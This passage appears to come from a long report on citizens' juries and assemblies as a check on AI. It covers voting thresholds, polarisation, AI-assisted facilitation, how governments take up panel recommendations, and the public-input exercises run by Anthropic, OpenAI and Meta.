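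The main advantage of a high threshold is that it prevents a small panel from passing proposals by luck. Suppose that half the public would support a proposal after the same briefing. If 29 people drawn at random voted according to their own opinions, the proposal would have a 50% chance of winning a simple majority, but only about one chance in 3,700 of getting 24 votes. The disadvantage is that many popular proposals fail. A proposal that three-quarters of the public would support after the briefing has only a 23% chance of getting 24 votes.

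A high threshold also favours whatever happens if the panel makes no recommendation. Because the proposal on jobs failed, the assembly gave the county no firm advice against replacing a whole department with AI. The opposite proposal, that the county may do this, would almost certainly have failed by a much wider margin. Organisers should therefore tell members what follows if a proposal fails, and perhaps put both versions to the vote when the subject is contested.

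Snohomish's organisers softened the effect by including proposals that won between 50% and 80% of the vote in the report, labelled as having "broad support". This was sensible, because councillors can see that 23 members voted for the proposal to protect jobs and six did not. Publishing every vote count and a short statement from the minority would be better still.

Members voted anonymously on their phones, which made it easier to disagree with the people at their table. But Barrett and Greene report that members could watch the count on a screen as votes came in. One vote decided the result, so a member who waited could have known how their vote would affect it. Hiding the count until everyone has voted would prevent this without any drawback.

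### When discussion drives people apart

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another. One cause is that most of the arguments they hear support the view they already held. Another is that people want to fit in, so they move towards what the group seems to approve of.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put people from left-leaning Boulder, Colorado, into small groups with one another, and did the same in conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder participants were further to the left and those in Colorado Springs further to the right, even in the answers they gave privately. Differences of opinion within the groups had also shrunk.

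These groups had no facilitators or balanced briefing material, and the researchers had deliberately put like-minded people together. In 2019, by contrast, Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll called America in One Room, which used mixed, moderated groups and balanced briefing material. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them furthest, and they came to dislike each other less. A control group that stayed at home did not change in the same way.

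These two studies don't make clear whether the mix of people or the way the organisers ran the discussion made the difference. An experiment in Finland by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä helps to separate the two. They sorted people by their opinions on immigration and gave both like-minded and mixed groups facilitators, information and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people in the groups opposed to immigration became more tolerant of it. This gives some support to letting benefit claimants meet on their own before joining the rest of a jury, as long as they have a facilitator and the same briefing as everyone else.

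Snohomish's members disagreed strongly at the start, but some of their views grew closer. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted the county to make the most of AI, said he had come to think more about its social effects. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county using AI altogether but came to see its value for services such as translation. These accounts come from interviews with a few members who stayed to the end, so they cannot show how the whole group's views changed. The organisers planned an independent evaluation, which could show more if it recorded everyone's opinions before the first session.

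Agreement among members is not always a good sign. They may agree because they all heard the same one-sided witness, or because they are tired after a long session. The Snohomish vote, for example, took several hours.

### Using AI to run a panel on AI

AI tools can now transcribe, translate and summarise a panel's discussions, and draft its conclusions. For one of the largest tests, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements that the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the best ones. Members criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

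Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions were closer together afterwards. So the system was good at finding words that people could accept. But jurors also have to talk to one another and check whether claims are true, whereas these participants only wrote to a computer, and the system did not check their claims.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) tried a more modest tool in online conversations between people who disagreed about gun control. An AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase a message, and users could ignore the suggestions. The conversations improved, and people's opinions on guns stayed the same. This is reassuring because a tool that quietly changed panel members' opinions would be dangerous.

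AI can also summarise far more contributions than any group of facilitators could read. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that Sensemaker, a Google tool, analysed an online survey and found 2,370 ideas that at least 80% of respondents could agree on. Snohomish's assembly used the same threshold and passed 35. The survey reached people who would never attend a meeting, but respondents could click "agree" on an idea for more restaurants without thinking about its cost. Such a survey could help organisers choose topics for a jury, but it can't replace the jury's discussion.

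Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that organisers should ask whether a tool leaves members more or less able to deliberate without it. They think transcription and translation barely reduce that ability. A first summary by AI does some of the members' work for them, but they can still correct it. If AI does all the work of making sense of a discussion, members are no longer deliberating. Some practitioners say that presenting an AI summary to a group as "what you said" puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own words.

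The argument is plausible but rests mostly on reasoning, as Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge, because few of these tools have been adequately tested. One of the four also runs Dembrane, which develops technology for public participation. Their standard may be too strict for a commissioning body that mainly wants good advice. A member who cannot write well may contribute more with help from an AI tool, even if it doesn't teach them to write.

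A panel about AI has further reasons to be cautious about AI summaries. The company that supplies them may sell the kind of product the members are judging, or compete with a company that does. Some members may distrust the tool so much that they speak less freely, and Chwalisz and colleagues warn that using AI where people already distrust it could undermine trust in the whole process. In Snohomish, the members readily agreed that they disliked AI phone calls. An AI summary could also leave out one person's objection without anybody noticing, which could matter in an assembly where a single vote decided whether a proposal passed.

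Organisers can still allow AI in the room despite these problems. A member who speaks little English may be unable to take part without live translation, and members could learn something about the technology from seeing a summary go wrong. The organisers should ask members before using a tool, say who made it, and let them check anything it produces against a recording. The members should write the recommendations themselves.

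Some AI tools prompt members to think for themselves. In Japan, panel members have used one called Cartographer after an expert's talk to work out what they think and what they still don't understand before discussing the talk at their table. This fits Schmude and colleagues' finding that people study explanations more deeply on their own. Organisers can also encourage members to think for themselves without AI, as in Snohomish, where facilitators had members write down their thoughts and discuss them with one other person before speaking to a larger group.

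## Tying the recommendations to a decision

Uptake is researchers' word for what a commissioning body does with a panel's recommendations. Much of it depends on what the body arranges before the panel meets. South Korea's president promised in advance to accept his panel's verdict, and he did so within two days. Snohomish County's assembly passed 35 recommendations, and the council has apparently adopted none so far.

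Suppose the city council in the earlier example asks a jury about the software that flags benefit claims. The jury can act as a check only if the council has the power to sign or refuse the contract. Before the jury reaches its conclusions, the council should say how it will act on them. It should also set a date for a public reply to each recommendation, with reasons, so that it can't ignore the report. To catch evasive replies, the jurors need a paid meeting some months later where they can question the officials responsible. The council could go further and let a jury vote against the software stop the purchase, or at least delay it.

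A government's promise about how it will use a jury's recommendations needs to be public, because politicians can also make conflicting promises in private. In New South Wales, the state government paid for a citizens' jury on whether to require deposits on drink containers. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) repeats a report that the premier, Bob Carr, had promised the drinks industry he would not legislate, regardless of what the jury recommended.

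### A scale of power handed over

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements. Its "democracy levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, run from L0 to L5 and measure how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. The paper illustrates the levels with rules on how AI systems may persuade people. The table applies them to the city's software.

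| Level | What the democratic process does | The city's claims software |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The council consults a jury when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The jury writes conditions, which apply unless the council amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
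| L3 | Binds the authority | The conditions apply unless they are illegal or unworkable |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Any plan to buy software that scores residents triggers a binding jury |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Citizens' bodies, checking one another, also decide when juries meet and how they work |

For a commissioning body, the step from L1 to L2 probably matters most. If the council does nothing, a recommendation fails at L1 but takes effect at L2, so councillors who dislike it at L2 have to say so and vote against it. L2 also requires more work from the jurors, because they must write a recommendation that officials can carry out as it stands.

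A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority can bind itself to a bad decision if the process isn't good enough. For instance, a council bound by the 15% error limit that some of Snohomish's members wanted would have had to keep the limit even after discovering that it let through software that mostly flags honest people. An authority can reduce this danger by binding itself for a limited time, such as two years, or by using different levels for different decisions.

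The framework also covers whether the authority has committed itself publicly or only in private, whether it has the legal and technical means to bind itself, and whether any outside organisations are strong enough to hold it to its promise. The law can make it hard for public bodies to bind themselves. English courts, for example, don't let a council commit itself to following somebody else's view whatever the circumstances, but the council could still promise to adopt the jury's conditions unless it publishes good reasons for departing from them.

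### What researchers know about uptake

Goodin and Dryzek describe eight ways a mini-public can influence politics. It can make policy directly, feed into the ordinary policy process, inform public debate, or show politicians whether the public would accept a plan. It can also make a policy more legitimate, give people the confidence and organisation to press for change, oversee officials, and resist attempts to win over opponents by involving them. Goodin and Dryzek deliberately looked for successes, so their cases show that such influence is possible, but not how often it occurs.

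Their clearest case of a panel with formal power is from British Columbia. In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens considered how the Canadian province should elect its legislature. The legislature had set up the assembly by a unanimous vote, and the government had guaranteed a referendum on any new system the assembly proposed. It proposed one, and 57.7% of voters supported it in May 2005, just short of the 60% required to adopt it.

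In Leicester, England, a health authority wanted to dedicate Glenfield, one of the city's three hospitals, to planned care and move its heart unit elsewhere. Public donations had helped to pay for the unit, and 150,000 people signed a petition against the plan. A citizens' jury met for four days in March 2000. It agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care but chose a different one, which let the heart unit stay at Glenfield. The authority accepted this recommendation, and an administrator later called the jury "a way out for us".

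Influence is harder to establish when many people want the same thing. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held deliberative polls of their customers. The participants became much more supportive of energy conservation and said they would pay more for renewable power. The companies put more renewable energy in their plans, and in 1999 the legislature required electricity retailers to obtain about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Fishkin credits deliberative polling with much of this change. More cautious observers say the polls confirmed what advocates of renewable energy had argued for years but couldn't prove.

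Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on what mini-publics did to policy. They found that researchers ask three questions: whether later decisions match the recommendations, whether anybody with influence considered them, and whether the panel changed how officials make policy in the long run. Of these publications, 105 discuss the first question and 128 the second, but only 16 discuss the third. Many of the publications contain no new evidence. In a companion review, *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (2020), they count 71 empirical studies of the first question, 87 of the second and 13 of the third.

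The answers to the three questions can differ for the same panel. After a deliberative poll on energy in Canada, policy matched the participants' recommendations, but a detailed study found that politicians and interest groups had settled the policy by bargaining and that the poll had hardly mattered. A panel on energy and climate in Alberta got almost no press, yet the local council and its staff considered the panel's advice carefully when they wrote a new energy strategy. Canadian juries on transplanting animal organs into people led to no clear change in policy, but interviews a decade later showed that health officials had learned from the experience and adopted standard procedures for involving the public.

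This last kind of effect may be the most valuable for AI, because the technology will often be out of date by the time anyone acts on a report. It is also the easiest to claim without proof, since hardly anyone checks ten years later.

### The French climate convention

France made one of the strongest promises any government has made to a large panel, and the result is still in dispute. In April 2019, after months of protests that began over a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. The 150 members, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 and refused three, including a tax on dividends and a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h.

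Much of what Macron had accepted then changed or disappeared. Ministries rewrote many proposals while drafting a climate law, which parliament passed in July 2021. The members had also asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks, pending an assessment of their effects on health and the climate. This was not one of the three proposals Macron refused, but the state auctioned the 5G frequencies in autumn 2020 anyway. Even a modest power to delay the auction would have helped the members more than the president's general promise.

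Another proposal was to write protection of the climate and environment into the first article of the constitution. Macron promised a referendum, but both houses of parliament first had to approve the same text, and his opponents had a majority in the Senate. The two houses couldn't agree on the wording, and the government gave up in July 2021.

Counts of how many of the 149 proposals France adopted vary with the definition of adoption. Macron's figure of 146, or 98%, includes every proposal he accepted in principle. The government later said it had put more than 100 into effect, including some it had carried out only in part. In March 2021, before parliament had finished with the climate law, the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up about 10% unchanged and rejected just over half. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an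 average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their work.

These figures measure different things, so they could all be accurate. The promise would have been easier to check if Macron had said beforehand what would count as keeping it. "Without filter" could mean that parliament would vote on the members' exact words, or only that the government would not reject any proposal without reading it.

### Why counting adopted proposals misleads

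Even an agreed count would not show how much influence a panel had. Suppose the city's jury makes 20 recommendations, 15 of which officials had already planned to carry out. If the council adopts 14 of those and only one of the five that asked it to do something new, it can still announce that it has adopted 75% of the jury's advice.

Counting adopted recommendations is likely to favor panels that ask for cheap and familiar things. Jacquet and Van der Does cite a study of 571 proposals from 39 local participatory processes in Spain, not all of them mini-publics. A proposal's fate depended most on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy, and how much support it had within the municipality. A count also gives a leaflet about AI the same weight as a ban on automated benefit decisions.

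Advice that officials already agree with can still help a department that is losing an argument with the finance office, or get a stalled plan moving, as in Leicester. But a body that commissions a jury as a check on experts needs to know what happened when juries and experts disagreed.

The council could find out whether the jury affected its decision by recording its staff's position on the software before the jury meets. Publishing that position straight away might influence the jurors, so an auditor could hold it until they have reported. Anyone could then compare the staff's position, the jury's recommendations and the final contract. For each important change, an evaluator would also have to check the records and interview the people involved, because the change might have come from a lobbyist or a newspaper story making the same point as the jury.

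### Referendums in Ireland and a standing council in East Belgium

Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, so its citizens' panels advise politicians, who must then put any constitutional change to voters. The first national panel, the Constitutional Convention, met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each of its reports in parliament within four months. The convention recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also proposed.

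A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. In 2017 it recommended much wider access than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations for several months, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to lift the ban. Campaigners had worked for this for decades, so the assembly was not the only cause, but it showed hesitant politicians that ordinary people who had heard both sides might support a change the parties had long avoided.

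Politicians can still alter a panel's proposal before the vote. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting against. An assembly on gender equality had raised both subjects, but the government wrote a weaker clause on care than the assembly wanted. We therefore can't infer from the result what voters thought of the assembly's own proposal. A government that promises a referendum should also promise to use the panel's wording or explain publicly any changes.

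East Belgium (Ostbelgien) has a permanent citizens' council but no such referendums. Its strength is in following up on recommendations. Under a 2019 law, panel members present their recommendations in public to a committee of the regional parliament. The committee and the responsible minister must then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any they reject. Within about a year, they meet the members again to report on progress. The council monitors progress in the meantime, so follow-up continues after a panel disbands.

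This arrangement is hard to place on the democracy levels because citizens decide when a panel meets and what it discusses, as at the top of the scale, but the parliament may reject everything they recommend, as at L1. For a check on AI, control over the topic may be worth more than a binding vote on a question that officials chose, since a standing council could ask about a system that the government would rather not discuss. However, East Belgium has fewer than 80,000 people, and a minister there is much more likely to run into panel members than one in London or Washington.

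### What recipients promised on AI and brain data

Recent panels on AI and related technologies have received much weaker promises. The most practical of these panels was a British jury on neurotechnology. Neurotechnology covers devices that record signals from the brain and nervous system or send signals to them. It overlaps with AI because algorithms interpret the signals and companies could use the results in automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the jury to inform guidance it was writing for developers.

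Nesta's *A citizens' jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata* describes how 20 people met online three times over two weeks in March 2026. Most didn't want a blanket ban. They were comfortable with devices that help people sleep or warn a tired driver, but many opposed using brain data to monitor employees' focus or students' productivity. They wanted limits on its use in advertising and in automated decisions about services such as insurance. Many also wanted the law to treat brain data as a separate category.

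The regulator said it would draw on the results, its own research and talks with industry when it wrote the guidance, but it did not commit to answering each point. The jury's report came out on 22 July, and the guidance had still not appeared in August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026). The jury can't have caused most of the delay, since Electronic Specifier's *Warning of "real danger" surrounding neurotechnology* reported in 2023 that the regulator planned guidance by 2025.

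A jury has a good chance of influencing a document that officials are already writing, as the earlier juries on explaining AI decisions showed. But guidance can only explain the law, and the regulator can't create a new legal category. Lewis Silkin points out that a 2025 act lets a minister add brain data to the list of specially protected types of data. A government fund had paid for the jury, so it would have been reasonable to ask the minister beforehand to respond to any recommendations the regulator couldn't carry out itself.

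It will also be hard to tell what the jury changed. Mondaq reports that the regulator plans a workshop on consent, harmful design and secondary uses of data. The jurors worried about consent and secondary uses, but any data protection regulator would too. The jury may already have had some influence through legal advice. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies to give brain data the stronger protection now, partly because of the public expectations the jury expressed.

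The Belgian panel on AI in early 2024 had a much vaguer task. Its 60 members produced nine messages, which Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes as a general direction rather than highly specific measures. Some ideas in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) were fairly concrete, such as a minimum age for certain AI applications and a label on AI-generated works naming the artists the system drew on. The members also wrote that they had done their bit and now expected decision-makers to do theirs.

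The panel's hosts thanked its members warmly but promised almost nothing, and nobody who received the report had both a duty to answer it and much time left to do so. According to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the Belgian prime minister said on 25 May 2024 that the results "can feed into" EU policies, and a vice-president of the European Commission said they could inspire "all levels of governance". The prime minister lost an election two weeks later and announced his resignation, and Belgium's six-month EU presidency ended on 30 June.

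The European Commission runs its own panels and at least remains in office after they end. The latest one, on democratic resilience, finished on 22 November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states gave the Commission 23 recommendations, and that AI was one of many subjects they discussed. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work and build on the European Democracy Shield, which it had presented a year earlier. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), the final weekend was also meant to include an explanation of how the Commission would use the recommendations. Two weeks later, it is too early to expect results. But saying that the proposals will inform its work is an L1 promise, which the Commission could keep without changing anything.

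In spring 2026, 99 people spent a day at the University of Edinburgh discussing AI skills, infrastructure, health data and public oversight. They came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public, so this was a meeting of interested parties rather than a mini-public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents the resulting report, published in June, which recommends that the UK government set up a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. The announcement mentions no commitment from the British or Scottish government to respond. A permanent assembly would be a considerable advance on a single panel, but its reports could go unanswered every year unless government had a duty to reply.

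### Does a binding panel ask everyone else to obey blindly?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such panels the power to decide. Supporters usually say that a mini-public's members resemble the population but know more about the issue, because they have heard evidence and discussed it. In a 2015 article and a later book, *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont argues that these two claims conflict, because if the members change their minds as they learn, their final views no longer resemble everyone else's.

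A South Korean who wanted the two reactors cancelled cannot know whether she would have changed her mind if she had joined the panel of 471 strangers that voted to finish them, or stayed with the 40% who voted against. A government that tells her to accept the result because the panel reached it is therefore asking for blind deference. She can choose a party that shares her values and vote against it later if it disappoints her, but she can't do either with a panel. According to Jacquet and Van der Does, Lafont fears that such deference would bypass public debate and create a new elite.

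A panel can publish its reasons, and people who find them convincing are no longer deferring blindly. But then they agree because of the reasons, and the panel's vote adds little, which is close to Lafont's point. Publishing reasons also works badly when the evidence is secret. If a vendor shows the jurors confidential test results, other residents can't check whether the jury was right to rely on them.

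Defenders of panels can reply that people already defer to others. Few residents know how a council chose its software, and even fewer know how a company tested it. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers decisions by experts, but not to Lafont. She wants the wider public to take part in the argument, and replacing one small group with another doesn't achieve that.

One way to meet her objection is to keep panels advisory. Jacquet and Van der Does cite the theorists Landa and Pevnick, who favour this because members might follow their private interests or the officials running the panel might manipulate them. Under an advisory system nobody has to obey the panel, but officials can pick the recommendations they like and ignore the rest. They may also use the panel to justify what they had already decided, in which case the public defers to officials who claim to speak for it.

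Referendums answer the objection more fully. Voters in Ireland and British Columbia could hear a panel's arguments and still vote the other way, as they sometimes did. A country could hold a referendum on a broad rule, such as whether the police may use facial recognition in public places, but it could hardly hold one on every software contract. A national campaign also brings back much of the misinformation and party loyalty that panels are meant to reduce.

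Panels can also have the power to put a matter on the agenda while elected politicians make the decision. East Belgium's council has part of this power. The permanent citizens' assembly in Paris goes further, because it can propose legislation to the city council and monitor its policies. *Participatory AI* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) describes these powers and suggests that the assembly could take up the use of AI in the city's services. Lafont accepts this kind of role, and welcomes mini-publics that challenge majority opinion or draw attention to issues the public has neglected.

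The city could combine this agenda-setting power with a short delay. If two-thirds of the jurors opposed the claims software, the council would have to wait 60 days before signing the contract. During that time it would hold a public debate with the jurors present, and each councillor would then vote by name. A majority could still approve the purchase if the council published its reasons. Staff would keep checking claims as they do now, so the delay would cost the city little unless the vendor raised its price. At the next election, residents would know which councillors had overruled the jury and why.

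## Public panels run by AI companies

Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all asked members of the public for advice on decisions such as how a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should talk about elections or illness. Residents can vote out councillors who overrule a jury, but they cannot vote out the managers who make these decisions at an AI company.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly collected preferences. People voted on statements or ranked answers on their own, without having to defend their views. Participants in Meta's forums deliberated before giving their views. None of the exercises gave participants power over a decision, whereas South Korea's president promised to accept his panel's verdict.

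### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called the "constitution". A model writes two answers to the same request, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes similar answers more likely. An older method relies on many separate choices made by paid raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than those choices.

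The public can also write such principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used a survey company to recruit a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the company's data did not allow them to balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

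Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could contact the police, and a panel today might well want to discuss whether it should.

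To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score meant to protect minorities. Software sorted participants by their votes into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports.) For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree, and multiplied the two shares:

score = P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

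A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 95% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one agreed with it, it would score 0.855 and pass. If 98% and 70% agreed, it would score 0.686 and fail, even though about 88% of all participants supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair given this safeguard. But the score protects only the groups the software finds. If wheelchair users were spread evenly across both groups, they could all object to a statement without changing its score much.

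Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models in the same way, one on Anthropic's constitution and one on the public's.

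About half of the ideas appear in both documents. The public's version puts more emphasis on impartiality, on answers that are easy to understand and on adapting to people with disabilities.

| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher |
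| Helpfulness, in rating points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in rating points | 0 | 22 |

The ratings come from people who compared the models' answers, and each has a margin of error of about nine points. Only the gap in harmlessness was statistically significant, and only barely. A gap of that size means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's principles in about 53% of comparisons.

When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, which is to be expected when people ask for an impartial chatbot. As a result, its answers matched those of Americans less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum.

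Landemore cites the lower bias as evidence that public input can make a model better. The experiment shows that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it much worse, but it is weaker evidence that public input improved the model, because it compared only one model of each kind and Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) noted too.

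### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The experiment did affect a product, but the effect was small for a list of 95 ideas. Anthropic used no public process to write the constitution it published in January 2026.

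The 2023 method would not have worked well for the new document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a text that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, and people can't write a long argument by voting on single sentences. Huang and colleagues also admit that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A panel could discuss such conflicts over several days, but this would take much more time than the Polis participants had.

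*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues for publishing Claude's constitution. Carlsmith helped write it but was speaking only for himself. Publication lets people see what a company is trying to make its model do, criticise it, and tell intended behaviour from mistakes. This is useful, but the company can still ignore any comment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it.

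Anthropic has since interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to its *Societal Impacts*. Landemore reports that an AI interviewer questioned them in 70 languages within a week. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that in June the company called for a coordinated way to slow AI development if the risks grow too fast, and planned discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI firms.

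None of these was a mini-public. The 81,000 participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so their answers are weak evidence about people who avoid AI. The later talks were with experts and organised groups.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design methods for consulting the public. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow within the law. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on democratic governance chose the winners.

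| Team | What it built or tried |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Workshops in which experts worked out what matters in particular scenarios |
| Collective Dialogues | A process for drafting policies with AI and finding wording that opposed groups support |
| Deliberation at Scale | Online discussions of AI policy |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot that discussed scenarios with people and summed up their values on cards |
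| Energize.AI | A platform for finding rules that opposed groups support |
| Generative Social Choice | A mathematical method for picking a few statements that represent the range of opinion |
| Inclusive.AI | Votes in which people spread tokens over statements to show how strongly they felt |
| Rappler | Focus groups in the Philippines, online and in person |
| Recursive Public | Another process for finding proposals with support across opposed groups |
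| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African creatives when their designs contribute to machine learning |

These projects tested methods and did not decide anything about ChatGPT, but some of their findings matter to anyone organising a panel. Public opinion often changed, sometimes from day to day. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more enthusiastic about the models' behaviour. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other Philippine languages. Collective Dialogues produced AI guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans in its American sample supported.

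In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Its largest published exercise so far concerned the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranking four possible answers to each and giving their reasons. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the requests.

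OpenAI compared these rankings with those of an AI model that it had told to apply the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This doesn't quite show that 80% of the public's views match the document, because the model was trained on data about human preferences, and those preferences may have influenced how it applied the rules. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite considerable support, because someone could use it to target individual voters on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting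 adults.

The refusal on political content was defensible. Participants had ranked answers to individual requests, and OpenAI had not asked them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. With a proper briefing, they might have agreed with the company. But a survey of preferences is a poor check on a developer, because the developer can always reply that the participants weren't fully informed.

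OpenAI's employees still make the final decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, that staff from many departments approve it, and that public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. Landemore, who advised the 2023 grant programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

### Meta's Community Forums

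Of the three companies' exercises, Meta's forums most resemble the panels that governments commission. After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta held a forum in December 2022 on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds. Meta reports 6,488 participants from 32 countries. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran the forum as a deliberative poll over a weekend, in 23 languages. Software moderated the video discussions, prompting quiet participants to speak and intervening when people were rude. An outside advisory committee checked the briefing material, and a control group answered the same questionnaires without taking part.

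The main question was how far companies such as Meta should police members-only spaces, which people choose to join and where they may expect privacy. Participants considered 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab published the changes in their opinions, some of which appear below.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
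|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| Platforms should act against creators of spaces with repeated bullying | 57% | 67% |
| Creators of such spaces should have to take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Users should receive a notice when they enter such a space | 76% | 85% |
| Platforms should remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |
| Platforms should ban creators of such spaces from making more | 38% | 45% |

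Participants wanted Meta to intervene but stopped short of the harshest penalties. Afterwards, 79% were confident that the company would take their results seriously.

Meta credits the forum with a direct role in one change. The company gave creators of public worlds a tool called mute assist, which detects speech automatically. But the forum concentrated on members-only spaces, although it asked about public ones too, and Meta doesn't link the tool to any of the 56 proposals. Participants who spent a weekend on those proposals would find it hard to tell what became of most of them.

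The next forum, in October 2023, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide how generative AI interacts with users. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions on some questions changed by as much as 20.5%. By the end, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans and chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

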